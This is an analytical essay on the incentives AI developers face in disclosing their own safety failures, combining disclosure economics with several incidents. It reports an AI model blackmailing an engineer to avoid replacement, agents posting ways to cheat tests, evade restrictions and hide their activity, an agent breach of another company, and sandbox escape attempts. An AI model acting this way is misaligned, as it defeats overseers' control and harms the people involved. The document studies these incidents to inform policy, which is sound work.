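Researchers solve the selection problem with experiments that randomly assign participants to read one of two versions of a story about a company in trouble. In one version the company announces the problem, and in the other someone else reveals it. Researchers call announcing it first "stealing thunder", a term from trial law, where lawyers sometimes reveal a weakness in their own case before the other side can. Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) and several other teams found that people judged an organisation more favourably when it broke the news itself.

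How much a company benefits from owning up seems to depend on its existing reputation. *Softening the blow* (2014) found that self-disclosure considerably reduced the damage for some companies but made no difference for those with a good reputation. The benefit came from people finding the company more trustworthy, so a company they already trusted may have had little to gain. A developer known for caution might therefore benefit less from disclosing a failure than one that people distrust.

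*Weathering the crisis* (Lee, 2016) found that stealing thunder, or disclosing bad news before others do, worked better when people did not notice that the company was trying to persuade them. This could be a problem for AI developers, because some people regard alarming test results as advertising for a model's power.

It is unclear whether confessing makes the failure look less severe or the company look better. Lee found that confessing did not change how severe people thought the crisis was. But *How to tell the crisis*, which studied companies that reported their own legal violations, found that perceived severity and anger, in combination with the company's record of social responsibility, helped explain how self-reporting affected people's attitudes.

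Zhou and Shin, in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, compared six pairs of real crises in Western and non-Western cultures and concluded that disclosing a crisis first may not work equally well everywhere. Six pairs are too few to show where it works best, and because real companies choose whether to disclose, other differences between them may explain the results.

### Owning up to AI errors

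In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot admits its own mistake. They had 120 people talk for about 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. A third later got the correction from Drew, a third from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry and a third from a webpage.

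All three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally. But participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.79 when Dr. Kerry corrected it and 4.76 when the webpage did. The difference is about 0.8 points, or 0.6 standard deviations, though the 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.2 to 1.4 points. The test statistics imply that the comparison included only 102 of the 120 participants.

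Sen and Lee conclude that Drew did not damage its credibility by correcting itself. Their experiment cannot establish this, because Drew made an error in every group. It can still measure the difference between the penalties for owning up and being found out, since the trust Drew would have had without the error cancels out when we subtract one from the other.

Drew's errors were minor, and nobody accused it of hiding them. Exposure of a real cover-up would probably do more damage. But users might give a company less credit for a press release about its model than they gave Drew for correcting itself in conversation.

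The content of an apology may also matter. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) asked 162 people to compare a rote chatbot apology, an empathic one and one that explained the error. People generally preferred the explanation, though this varied with the type of error. Their preference doesn't show that they would trust the chatbot again.

Another pair of experiments measured reliance. Participants received advice from an AI or a human expert, saw the adviser make a large error, and then received an apology or none. *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a summary of the research by the consultancy OwnYourAI, reports that a simple apology from the AI did not restore reliance. When the task had a right answer, such as estimating a weight, blaming outside factors worked better for the AI than admitting its own limitations. The result needs checking against the original paper. If it holds, a developer could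 benefit from admitting an error but blaming outside factors, though a false excuse would give the developer a second failure to hide.

The same summary reports that reliance fell further after the AI's error than after the human's. Qin, Zhou and Zhong found in *Why human mistakes hurt more?* that negative emotions were stronger after human errors, whether minor or severe. Both results could be right, because people may get angrier with a person but find it easier to stop using a machine.

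### Whether the discount shrinks as failures get worse

These experiments do not settle whether owning up helps less after a severe failure, because researchers have mostly varied the company's reputation, people's awareness of its motives, or the type of crisis rather than its severity. For example, *Should the shady steal thunder?* compared harm from products with moral harm, either of which can be minor or severe.

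Some indirect evidence suggests that owning up helps less when the failure is more severe. *Exploring the effects of accepting responsibility and stealing thunder* notes that accommodating responses have been ineffective in extreme crises that cause moral outrage, but proposes that stealing thunder, or disclosing the crisis before others do, might work better. Research summarised by the newsletter Science Says found that humour made people more forgiving when an AI recommended the wrong colour of jumper, but not when it refused a refund the customer was owed. The humour finding is weak evidence because joking about an error is very different from disclosing it.

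A direct test of whether severity changes the benefit of owning up would need a large sample. Suppose owning up leaves trust half a standard deviation higher than being found out does after a minor failure, and a quarter higher after a severe one. The study would need four groups, one for each combination of minor or severe and announced or exposed. It would need about 500 people in each group, or 2,000 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two effects. *Should the shady steal thunder?* had 273 people in eight groups.

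### Michigan's disclosure of medical errors

The University of Michigan's health system provides evidence from outside the laboratory. It adopted a general policy of disclosing medical errors, so it had less freedom to choose which ones to admit.

Until 2001 the health system usually gave patients' claims to defence lawyers. From July 2001 it investigated each claim itself. When it found an error, it admitted fault and offered compensation; otherwise it explained why it had found none and defended the case. By February 2003 it had combined this process with its patient safety work and was also acting on injuries its staff reported.

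*Liability Claims and Costs* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compares claims from before July 2001 with those from after February 2003. The table gives monthly claim rates per 100,000 hospital discharges and outpatient visits.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new claims | 7.03 | 4.52 | −36% |
| Claims that led to a lawsuit | 2.13 | 0.75 | −65% |
| Other claims | 4.90 | 3.77 | −23% (not statistically significant) |
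| Liability costs per $1,000 of operating revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 | −59% |

The programme may not have caused all of this improvement. Kachalia and colleagues had no comparison group of hospitals, and claims were falling across Michigan in the later years, possibly because the state had limited malpractice damages in 1994. The health system's actuaries had tried to allow for outside factors in their cost forecast. Actual costs from 2003 to 2008 were about 39% below that forecast, which may be a better estimate of the saving than 59%.

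Besides disclosing errors, the programme compensated patients and tried to prevent the same errors from recurring, so there may have been fewer injuries to sue over. Kachalia and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to hospitals that disclose errors without offering compensation. For the same reason, they may not apply to an AI developer that publishes a failure but offers the victims nothing.

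Kachalia and colleagues did not compare injuries of different severity, so their study does not show whether openness helps most when the harm is severe. The large fall in lawsuits might suggest that it does, because lawsuits are probably more common after serious injuries, but a patient's decision to sue is part of the penalty, not a measure of severity.

The study is good evidence that a large organisation can admit its errors without being overwhelmed by claims. It is weaker evidence about the effects of publicity, because a hospital can tell one patient privately, whereas a developer that publishes a failure also informs its competitors, regulators and the press.

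### Three AI disclosures

In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed an alarming result from a test of its model Claude Opus 4. Claude worked as an assistant at an imaginary company and read emails suggesting that another model would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair, and did so in 84% of runs in one version of the test. Anthropic had designed the test to leave the model few other options.

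Many news outlets ran headlines about Claude blackmailing people who tried to replace it, and explained only in the article that the set-up was artificial and the engineer fictional. Anthropic later ran similar tests on other developers' models and found that many of them also resorted to blackmail. A reader who saw only the first headlines could easily have concluded that Claude was unusually dangerous, when Anthropic had just been the first to publish.

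The coverage doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic much. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $183 billion that September. Fast growth could be hiding a small penalty, but a large one is unlikely.

OpenAI's agents posted on the German wiki for roughly two months, starting in May 2026. They shared ways to cheat on tests, get around OpenAI's restrictions and disguise what they were doing, according to NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, which carries Reuters' report. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the posts in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agents. Reuters published the story on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day.

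The wiki was largely dormant and the posts did little harm, so much of the criticism concerned OpenAI's silence. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two members of Congress had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer. He promised hearings if the Democrats won the House.

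Exposure also encouraged people to look for other sites that agents had used. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding some, and Fortune (2026) reported 12 more. A developer that announces a failure can also prompt searches, but it can reduce interest by publishing a full list of affected sites.

How much OpenAI concealed is still in dispute. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* argues that OpenAI, in its statement, seemed to acknowledge having known well before the Reuters story. OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's question about this.

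Hugging Face announced the breach of its own servers five days before OpenAI said publicly that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face was the victim, so people had less reason to punish it however the news came out, and we would learn little from a mild reaction about the discount for owning up. OpenAI's admission was partly voluntary, because Hugging Face had not named the company. OpenAI later let outside investigators work at its offices over six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They published their report on 26 August. Nine days later, people learned from the wiki story that OpenAI had kept quiet about another incident, which put at risk any credit it had gained for openness about this one.

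OpenAI's two incidents come closest to a fair comparison because they involved the same company in the same summer. OpenAI admitted the more severe one, the breach of Hugging Face, but did not disclose the milder one. The breach still drew the stronger official response, so if disclosure softened that response, the effect was too small to outweigh the difference in severity. A better comparison would need two failures of similar severity, one announced by the company and one exposed by others.

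### Does harsh coverage teach developers to stay silent?

The coverage of Claude's blackmail test illustrates a common worry that bad press discourages voluntary disclosure. Developers decide which tests to run and which results to publish. If one company's honest report leads to headlines about a dangerous model, while a competitor with a similar model says nothing and avoids them, both have a reason to publish less next time.

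The opposing view is that publicity makes disclosure useful. Customers and officials rarely read system cards, so they depend on the press for news of dangerous behaviour. Softer coverage might keep developers publishing, but it would reduce the pressure on them to fix what they found.

Anthropic's later conduct fits the second view better. After the blackmail headlines, it published how often Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its sandbox, and it announced its July 2026 breaches before the victims noticed them. But Anthropic presents itself as a safety-focused company, so bad headlines may be less likely to deter it than any other developer. Another developer could have dropped a test without outsiders knowing.

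OpenAI's silence about the wiki is weak evidence for the first view. It came while executives were dealing with the fallout from Hugging Face, but that fallout followed a real attack, and developers may respond differently to harsh coverage of a test finding they disclosed voluntarily. OpenAI also said that the wiki activity was similar to misalignment it had already disclosed. After Reuters exposed the incident, OpenAI promised a framework for reporting such cases, so harsh coverage of silence may encourage disclosure.

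Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that lawmakers should expand disclosure laws because voluntary reporting has limits. A legal duty to disclose would make the dispute matter less for the incidents it covered, but developers would still decide how hard to look for failures.

Michigan's experience suggests that openness to outsiders doesn't have to stop people inside an organisation from reporting problems. Staff and others reported 2,660 incidents and concerns to the health system's risk managers in the last financial year before the programme, and 15,650 in 2008. Reports had already risen from 360 in 1998 to 2,622 in 2000, so the programme cannot explain all of the increase. Doctors also had some protection because the health system usually settled claims in its own name, whereas an AI developer has no larger institution to take the blame for it.

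The best evidence would come from comparing similar findings released on busy and quiet news days, and checking whether the developer published the same test for its next model. If developers more often stopped publishing tests that had attracted heavy coverage, that would support the worry that coverage discourages disclosure.

An outside auditor would need to see the full list of tests each developer ran, including unpublished ones. Otherwise researchers could not tell whether a developer had stopped running a test or had run it again and withheld the result.

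## When a developer gains by disclosing

Economists have an argument, called unravelling, that companies will disclose bad news about their products even when no law requires it, because customers will take silence as a sign of something worse. Several of its premises fail for AI evaluations, and each one that fails gives developers a different reason to keep quiet.

### The unravelling argument

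*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. If the seller says there are at least six, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. If the seller says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number, even with no competitors.

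Applied to a developer with a failure to disclose, the argument has five premises:

- The developer knows how severe the failure is.
- Outsiders know that it knows.
- The developer can be silent or vague but cannot lie, because others can check what it says.
- Disclosure costs nothing apart from the penalty for the failure itself.
- Outsiders assume the worst that fits what the developer has said.

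Suppose three developers have each had one failure, and outsiders know this but not which failure was worst. If outsiders knew how severe each failure was, they would impose a penalty of 10 on developer A, 40 on B and 70 on C. They give each developer that stays silent the average of these penalties across all the silent developers.

| Who has disclosed | Penalty for silence | Who gains by disclosing next |
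|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | A, whose penalty falls from 40 to 10 |
| A | 55 | B, whose penalty falls from 55 to 40 |
| A and B | 70 | Nobody: C's penalty is 70 either way |

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same conclusion for a salesman facing a customer and a regulated firm facing its regulator. If communication is free and the regulator can detect any withholding, the regulator should adopt "extreme skepticism" and the firm should disclose everything. A law against lying would then make a law requiring disclosure unnecessary.

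Grossman also assumed that the seller would never deal with the buyer again, which gives the seller the strongest reason to mislead. AI developers rely on repeat customers, so in this respect they have more reason than his apple seller to be open.

### When disclosure has its own cost

Verrecchia (1983) added a fixed cost of disclosure, such as the value of what competitors learn. Suppose it is 20. Disclosing then costs A 30, which is still less than the 40 for staying silent. But it costs B 60, which is more than the 55 for staying silent alongside C, so the unravelling stops after A. Richardson (2001) summarises the result in *Discretionary Disclosure* as meaning that the higher the cost, the better the news has to be before a company will disclose it.

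Whether B discloses also depends on what outsiders expect. If they already believed that only the worst developer would stay silent, B would lose 70 by staying silent and 60 by disclosing, so it would disclose. Both outcomes are stable, but the companies prefer the one with less disclosure. Smith proves this preference for the general case in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Here B and C both do better when B stays silent, and A does equally well either way. Developers therefore share an interest in keeping silence normal.

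Disclosing AI evaluations also has drawbacks. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists several reasons why companies leave safety research unpublished: it can help competitors, it can show adversaries which protections to defeat, and writing a paper takes time. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) adds that others could use a dataset for testing dangerous abilities to train a model to have them. Results can also show competitors that they are falling behind, which may lead them to sacrifice safety to catch up.

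Smith mentions a common criticism of Verrecchia's model, which is that it assumes the cost of disclosure is the same for every company. In AI, that cost probably rises with the severity of the failure. A detailed account of how an AI model helped design a weapon would be far more useful to an attacker than one of how it gave a wrong refund policy. If so, developers would have the strongest reason to withhold findings about the most severe failures.

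A developer can reduce this disadvantage by publishing the conclusion and giving the details only to people it trusts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants favoured a tiered system like this, in which the public would get general findings and trusted technical bodies would get detailed scenarios.

### When outsiders do not know what the developer knows

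Unravelling also fails if a silent developer might have nothing to report. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asks why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect future earnings. One of his explanations is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news.

Suppose a developer may or may not have tested a model for some dangerous behaviour. If it has, the finding is equally likely to deserve a penalty of 10, 40 or 70. If it hasn't, the expected penalty is the average of these, 40. Developers whose findings deserve 10 or 40 disclose them, so a silent developer either has a finding that deserves 70 or has not tested.

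| Chance that the developer has not tested | Penalty for silence | Saving from hiding a severe finding |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 0 |
| 10% | 62.5 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 47.5 | 22.5 |
| 90% | 41.1 | 28.9 |

A developer with a severe finding gains by hiding it even if outsiders see only a 10% chance that it has not tested. The less testing outsiders expect, the more the developer gains. A developer that has not tested loses, because outsiders suspect it may be hiding a finding.

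Smith suggests using this model where outsiders do not know whether a result exists, as with drug trials, and Verrecchia's where managers obviously have the information. Both situations occur in AI. Everyone knows that a developer has measured how well a new model writes code, but few outsiders know whether it has tested for a newly suspected behaviour. It can be even harder for outsiders to infer that an incident has occurred. Before August 2026, nobody outside OpenAI could have treated its silence about the German wiki as bad news, because they had no reason to think it had anything to disclose.

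Outsiders can learn that evidence exists without seeing it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that when outside evaluators work inside a developer, their agreement could let the developer block publication of the findings but still require it to disclose the purpose and dates of the work. If the developer then blocked publication, outsiders would know that it had findings it did not want them to see, which is close to the case in the first row of the table.

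### When people do not read silence as bad news

All this assumes that outsiders draw the right conclusion from silence, and many people do not. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game where one player could disclose or withhold private information before another player had to act. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The players who withheld information were fairly good at predicting how the others would react.

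In the three-developer example, if outsiders penalized a silent developer 50 instead of the correct 70, staying silent would reduce C's penalty by 20.

Because feedback is so important, AI users have few chances to learn to be suspicious of a developer's silence. They see a chatbot's wrong answers every day, but they hardly ever find out what a silent developer knew. A regulator that can inspect internal records has many more chances to learn.

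Customers may not look for evidence. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that people can't judge the safety of a complex AI model directly, any more than they can judge aviation software. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI companies can therefore gain more users by seeming trustworthy, or by flattering people, than by publishing information people can verify. The argument is theoretical, but it fits the growth in ChatGPT's use after the breach of Hugging Face.

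The premise that outsiders can check a developer's claims is only partly true. Grossman contrasts a doctor's class rank, which a patient can verify, with a claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to verify. Anthropic's figure for how often Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its sandbox is specific, like a class rank, but outsiders would need the same test and model version to confirm it.

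Grossman's solution for claims that buyers cannot verify is a warranty. A carmaker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and buyers will distrust a carmaker that refuses. An AI developer could similarly promise to pay for any harm its agents do to customers. Customers would learn less about catastrophic risks from such a promise, because the developer might be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

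The most damaging of these failures is probably that outsiders do not know which tests a developer has run. A sceptical regulator can make up for credulous customers, and tiered disclosure can lower costs, but nobody can infer anything from a developer's silence about a test they have never heard of.

### A rule for disclosing one failure

If silence is possible, a developer that cares only about penalties should disclose a failure when:

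Penalty for disclosing < chance of exposure × penalty for exposure

A developer might lose 2 by disclosing a minor failure and 6 if someone else exposes it, with a 20% chance of exposure. Staying silent has an expected loss of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, which is less than 2, so the developer hides the failure. With a severe failure, the developer might lose 20 by disclosing and 60 if exposed, with a 50% chance of exposure. Staying silent then has an expected loss of 0.5 × 60 = 30, which is more than 20, so the developer discloses.

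The two decisions differ only because the chances of exposure differ. In both cases exposure causes three times as much loss as disclosure, so the developer gains by disclosing if the chance of exposure is above one in three. If volunteers searching the web for rogue agents raised the chance of exposing the minor failure to 40%, the expected loss from silence would be 2.4, compared with 2 from disclosure, and the developer would disclose that failure too.

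The result for the severe failure depends on how much the developer gains by disclosing it, which experiments have not established for severe failures. If the developer lost 40 by disclosing the failure, it would hide it, because it would still lose only 30 by staying silent.

The developer can also wait. Smith cites research by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer showing that a company that expects other news to come out soon gains by waiting to decide whether to disclose. A developer might disclose a failure only when a journalist starts asking questions. This works less well if officials treat late disclosure as a failure in itself, as the White House did over Anthropic's visa applications.

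Companies disclose bad news more often than simple models predict. Smith mentions a study that found this for earnings forecasts, and suggests that managers may want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits over late disclosure. Anthropic's disclosure of its July breaches could be an example, since the victims had noticed nothing. Anthropic may have valued its reputation, or thought exposure was more likely after OpenAI's breach made people look for similar cases.

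### Grading a failure just below a threshold

A threshold gives developers a reason to dispute how severe a failure was. Suppose the penalty is 1 for any failure below the threshold and 20 for any above it. A developer whose failure is slightly above the threshold can reduce its penalty from 20 to 1 by getting the failure graded slightly below.

Checking some of the grades would help, but the regulator might have to check many. If it reviews a quarter of cases and imposes a penalty of 60 for a false grade, cheating has an expected cost of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 60 = 15.75, which is still less than the 20 that honest grading costs. The regulator would have to review about 32% of cases before cheating cost more than honest grading.

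A developer can sometimes get a lower severity grade without lying. If reasonable estimates of the possible damage run from $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion, it can choose and defend one below California's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators may disagree, but *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) found no clear way to settle disputes between a company and its contracted evaluators over how severe a finding is.

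Developers can also train a model to do just well enough to pass a known test without making it safer elsewhere. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) gives the comparable example of an employer that announces it will fire anyone whose output falls below a certain level. Some employees respond by neglecting useful work that the employer does not measure. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* warns that widely available safety tests could produce models whose good behaviour is only superficial.

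A developer that wrote the threshold itself can change it. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures changes that frontier developers made to their own safety frameworks without announcing them. It considers an innocent explanation, that the people who write the list of changes record the ones they intended and overlook the rest. Such omissions would not favour changes that tighten the rules over changes that loosen them. If developers announced most of the tightening changes and few of the loosening ones, carelessness would be a poor explanation.

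The incentive to cheat is much weaker when penalties rise gradually. If each level of severity adds 2 to the penalty, classifying a failure one level lower reduces the penalty by 2 rather than 19. Regulators still need some thresholds, because they can't investigate every minor failure.

### When minor failures already cost nearly everything

If the response to failures jumps at a threshold of severity, it mainly deters developers from crossing that threshold. A response that rises quickly for minor failures and then levels off does little to deter worse ones. Stigler illustrated this problem of marginal deterrence with a thief who would lose a hand for even a small theft, and so would risk no greater penalty by stealing more.

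For example, suppose a developer can spend 3 on monitoring that would stop a runaway agent early, turning a severe failure into a minor one. If a severe failure costs 20 and a minor one costs 2, the monitoring saves 18 whenever an agent runs away. If a minor failure already costs 18, the monitoring saves only 2, and the developer would not buy it even if an agent were certain to run away.

A developer that is already hiding one incident has a reason to hide the next. Suppose it would face a penalty of 60 if the first incident came out, and 65 if it had hidden both. Hiding the second would then raise its expected penalty by only 5 multiplied by the chance of exposure. Disclosing the second could do the developer much more harm, because it might lead investigators to the first.

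Penalties for minor failures should still be large enough to give developers a reason to prevent them, because some minor failures could have become severe. These penalties only need to be low enough to leave room for a much larger one when the failure is worse.

### The incentive not to test

The discussion so far assumes that the developer knows about its failure. But developers can often avoid finding out, so a penalty for disclosure gives them a reason not to test.

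Suppose a test costs 1 and has a 30% chance of finding a fault. If the developer finds one, it must disclose it, which costs 20, but fixing the fault saves 4 in later repairs and complaints. The expected cost of testing is:

1 + 0.3 × (20 − 4) = 5.8

If the developer doesn't test, there is still a 30% chance that the fault exists. If it does, it has a 10% chance of causing a public failure, with a penalty of 60. The expected cost is:

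0.3 × 0.1 × 60 = 1.8

A developer that cares only about its own costs will not test. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Expected cost of testing | Expected cost of not testing | Does testing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 1.8 | No |
| The test is free | 4.8 | 1.8 | No |
| An unfound fault has a 35% chance of causing a public failure | 5.8 | 6.3 | Yes |
| The penalty for a public failure is 200 | 5.8 | 6.0 | Yes |
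| Fixing the fault saves 18 | 1.6 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Disclosing the fault costs 6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | Yes |

Making the test free does not make testing worthwhile, because most of the developer's potential loss from testing comes from the faults it might find. Penalties for public failures would have to more than triple before the developer gained from testing. Reducing the penalty for disclosing a fault from 20 to 6 would also make testing worthwhile.

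The duty to disclose causes the problem in this example. If the developer could fix the fault without telling anyone, testing would have a small expected gain of 0.3 × 4 − 1 = 0.2. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) identified this effect in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*. If the law requires sellers to disclose any test results they have, sellers may choose not to test, and buyers can then believe that a silent seller has no results. Without such a law, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested and is hiding the result, so sellers have a reason to test and publish.

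Georgiadis's *Module 13* describes a related model that Shavell published in 1994. Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth 100 or 40, so an untested one sells for 70. If sellers have to disclose their results, a seller who tests gets 100 half the time and 40 the other half, which still averages 70, so the seller gains nothing by testing.

If disclosure is voluntary and buyers think half of sellers have tested, a silent seller gets 60, because buyers suspect some silent sellers of hiding bad results. A seller who tests can disclose a good result and get 100, or hide a bad one and get 60, for an average of 80. That is 20 more than the seller would get by not testing.

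In *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) find that either approach can be better overall. Mandatory disclosure gives consumers more of the information that companies already have, but companies gather more information if they can keep bad results to themselves. In their model, the choice makes no difference under strict liability, because the company has to pay for the harm whatever consumers know.

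The case for requiring AI developers to disclose safety failures depends partly on whether they can avoid learning about them. Developers will learn about some failures whether or not they test, such as a breach that the victim reports, so requiring them to disclose those doesn't discourage testing. A duty to disclose evaluation findings works better alongside a duty to test, because developers could otherwise avoid disclosure by not testing.

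A developer that has to test can still choose a weak test. Suppose a weak test finds only half of the faults and costs 1 to run, the same as the thorough test. Its expected cost is 1 + 0.15 × 16 = 3.4, plus 0.15 × 0.1 × 60 = 0.9 for the faults it misses, or 4.3 in total. The thorough test has an expected cost of 5.8, so a developer that must run one of the two will choose the weak one.

Outsiders may find it hard to notice when a developer has tested too little. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models test results as a lower bound on what an AI system can do, so a finding of no danger could mean that the system is safe or that the testers didn't look hard enough. The paper also considers how competition and policy can leave testing underdeveloped or give developers perverse incentives.

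Competition can also make testing more expensive. Askell and colleagues note that safety work takes time, which is costly if the first company to release a product gains a lasting advantage. They caution that it may not, since later companies can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If a month's delay cost the developer 5, testing in the original example would cost 10.8. Even if disclosure were free, testing would cost 4.8, still more than not testing.

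### Lower fines for companies that report themselves

A regulator can encourage disclosure by fining companies less when they report their own violations. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show that this need not weaken deterrence. Suppose a company that hides a violation has a 10% chance of being caught and fined 60, an expected fine of 6. If the fine for a self-reported violation is slightly less than 6, the company gains by reporting. The expected penalty for committing the violation is almost unchanged, and the regulator saves money because it investigates only the companies that don't report.

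The same fine would solve the testing problem in the earlier example. If disclosing a fault costs the developer 6, its expected penalty if it tests is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, the same as if it doesn't test. The test costs 1 and saves an average of 1.2 in repairs, so the developer is better off by 0.2 if it tests.

The discount for self-reporting has to be larger for failures that are harder to detect. Suppose the penalties for exposure in the earlier cases were all fines, and the regulator halved them for companies that reported themselves. The minor failure would cost 3 to report but only 1.2 on average to hide, so developers would keep hiding it. The severe failure would cost 30 either way. To attract reports of both, the regulator would have to charge less than 1.2 for the minor failure and less than 30 for the severe one. It would also have to estimate its chance of catching each kind of failure,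 which is difficult when it doesn't know how many it has missed.

Regulators also control only part of the penalty. Suppose disclosure costs the developer 20, of which 5 is a fine and 15 is lost business. Even if the regulator waives the fine, the expected cost of testing is 1 + 0.3 × (15 − 4) = 4.3, so the developer would still prefer not to test.

Developers could avoid most of the business they would lose by disclosing publicly if they reported failures confidentially to a regulator. But customers would know no more than before, and only the regulator could press developers to fix what they had found. Participants in the *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* workshop suggested legal protection for developers that disclose risks early.

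## What developers report in practice, and what rules change it

Companies report very few of their own AI failures. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,901 incidents at companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. The real share is probably lower, because public incident databases miss most undisclosed failures. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), which analyzed 202 privacy and ethical incidents, also found that developers report too little.

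### AI incidents in securities filings

Listed US companies file annual and quarterly reports, and a current report when something important happens. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked how often AI incidents appear in these filings. They took 1,389 incidents dated between 2019 and 2026 from the AI Incident Database and kept the 307 they could match to a listed US company. For each incident, they searched the company's filings from the following 12 months and graded the most specific mention they found.

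| Most specific mention in the company's filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Reports a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit, without clearly identifying the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
| Warns in general terms about the same technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Chincholikar and Chawla rechecked the three legal cases and moved one into the first row, which made the split five and two. Only 84 of the 278 general warnings matched what had happened in both the technology and the type of harm.

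To check whether the search had missed any disclosures, the researchers read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents in the bottom two rows and found none. But half of the 40 came from the last row, so the check covered only 20 of the 278 incidents with general warnings. Even with no errors in those 20, the error rate could be as high as about 14%, or 39 of the 278. At that rate, companies would still have disclosed only about 15% of the incidents.

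The sample is also narrow. It covers 21 companies, and Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of the incidents. It excludes 243 incidents at private companies, which then included OpenAI and Anthropic.

Most of the incidents that companies disclosed had cost them money or led to legal action. Zillow took charges of about $304 million when it closed a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise. Most of the others involved lawsuits or investigations. Companies disclosed none of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, and none of the 57 involving errors by generative AI.

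A likely reason is that companies must report large losses and major lawsuits in their filings, and then have to explain them. They face no comparable requirement to mention a chatbot's false answer that cost them nothing. Seven cases are too few to confirm this explanation, and three of them originally counted as disclosures only because the filing mentioned a legal consequence, so part of the pattern is true by definition.

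The missing disclosures do not prove that anyone broke the law. Companies have to disclose what is material, and no general US rule required them to report AI incidents during the study. An incident that costs $10 million would reduce an annual profit of $100 billion by 0.01%, which few investors would care about. Some of the companies had only hosted the harmful content, and others may have disclosed the incident on a blog or an earnings call, which the study did not search.

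It is unclear whether companies disclose severe incidents more often than less severe ones. They disclosed two of 42 severe incidents (4.8%), one of 50 moderate ones (2.0%) and four of 215 limited ones (1.9%). A study of this size could reliably detect a difference between severe and limited incidents only if companies disclosed at least about 13% of the severe ones.

### Warnings before the event

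Filings can also warn investors about a type of harm before it happens. Allmendinger and colleagues sorted incidents and warnings into 24 types of risk and checked whether they matched. In half of the 1,901 cases, the company did not mention the incident's type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. When the researchers counted a warning about any AI harm as a match, 26% of incidents still had no match.

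Companies' filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to news media or elections. For example, Alphabet's filings had warned of the kind of harm done in November 2024 when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not of the kind done that same month when changes to its search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

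Investors in the British misconduct cases made a similar distinction when they punished companies for wronging customers but not outsiders. A harm to people who can neither sue nor take their business elsewhere is unlikely to cost the company much, so the company can leave it out of its filings.

Warnings may also reduce the penalty for a later failure. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and others that found share prices reacted less to incidents when the company had already disclosed its AI risks. This could be because the warnings made the incidents less surprising. If so, companies have a reason to list every AI risk in general terms, whether or not they expect any of them.

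British companies' annual reports are no more informative about actual harm. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify 9,821 reports published between 2020 and early 2026. The model flagged seven that seemed to disclose harm caused by AI, but Jaworski and Sutton read the passages and found that only four reports described a real incident. The sample they used to check the model contained no cases of harm, so it is unclear how many the model missed.

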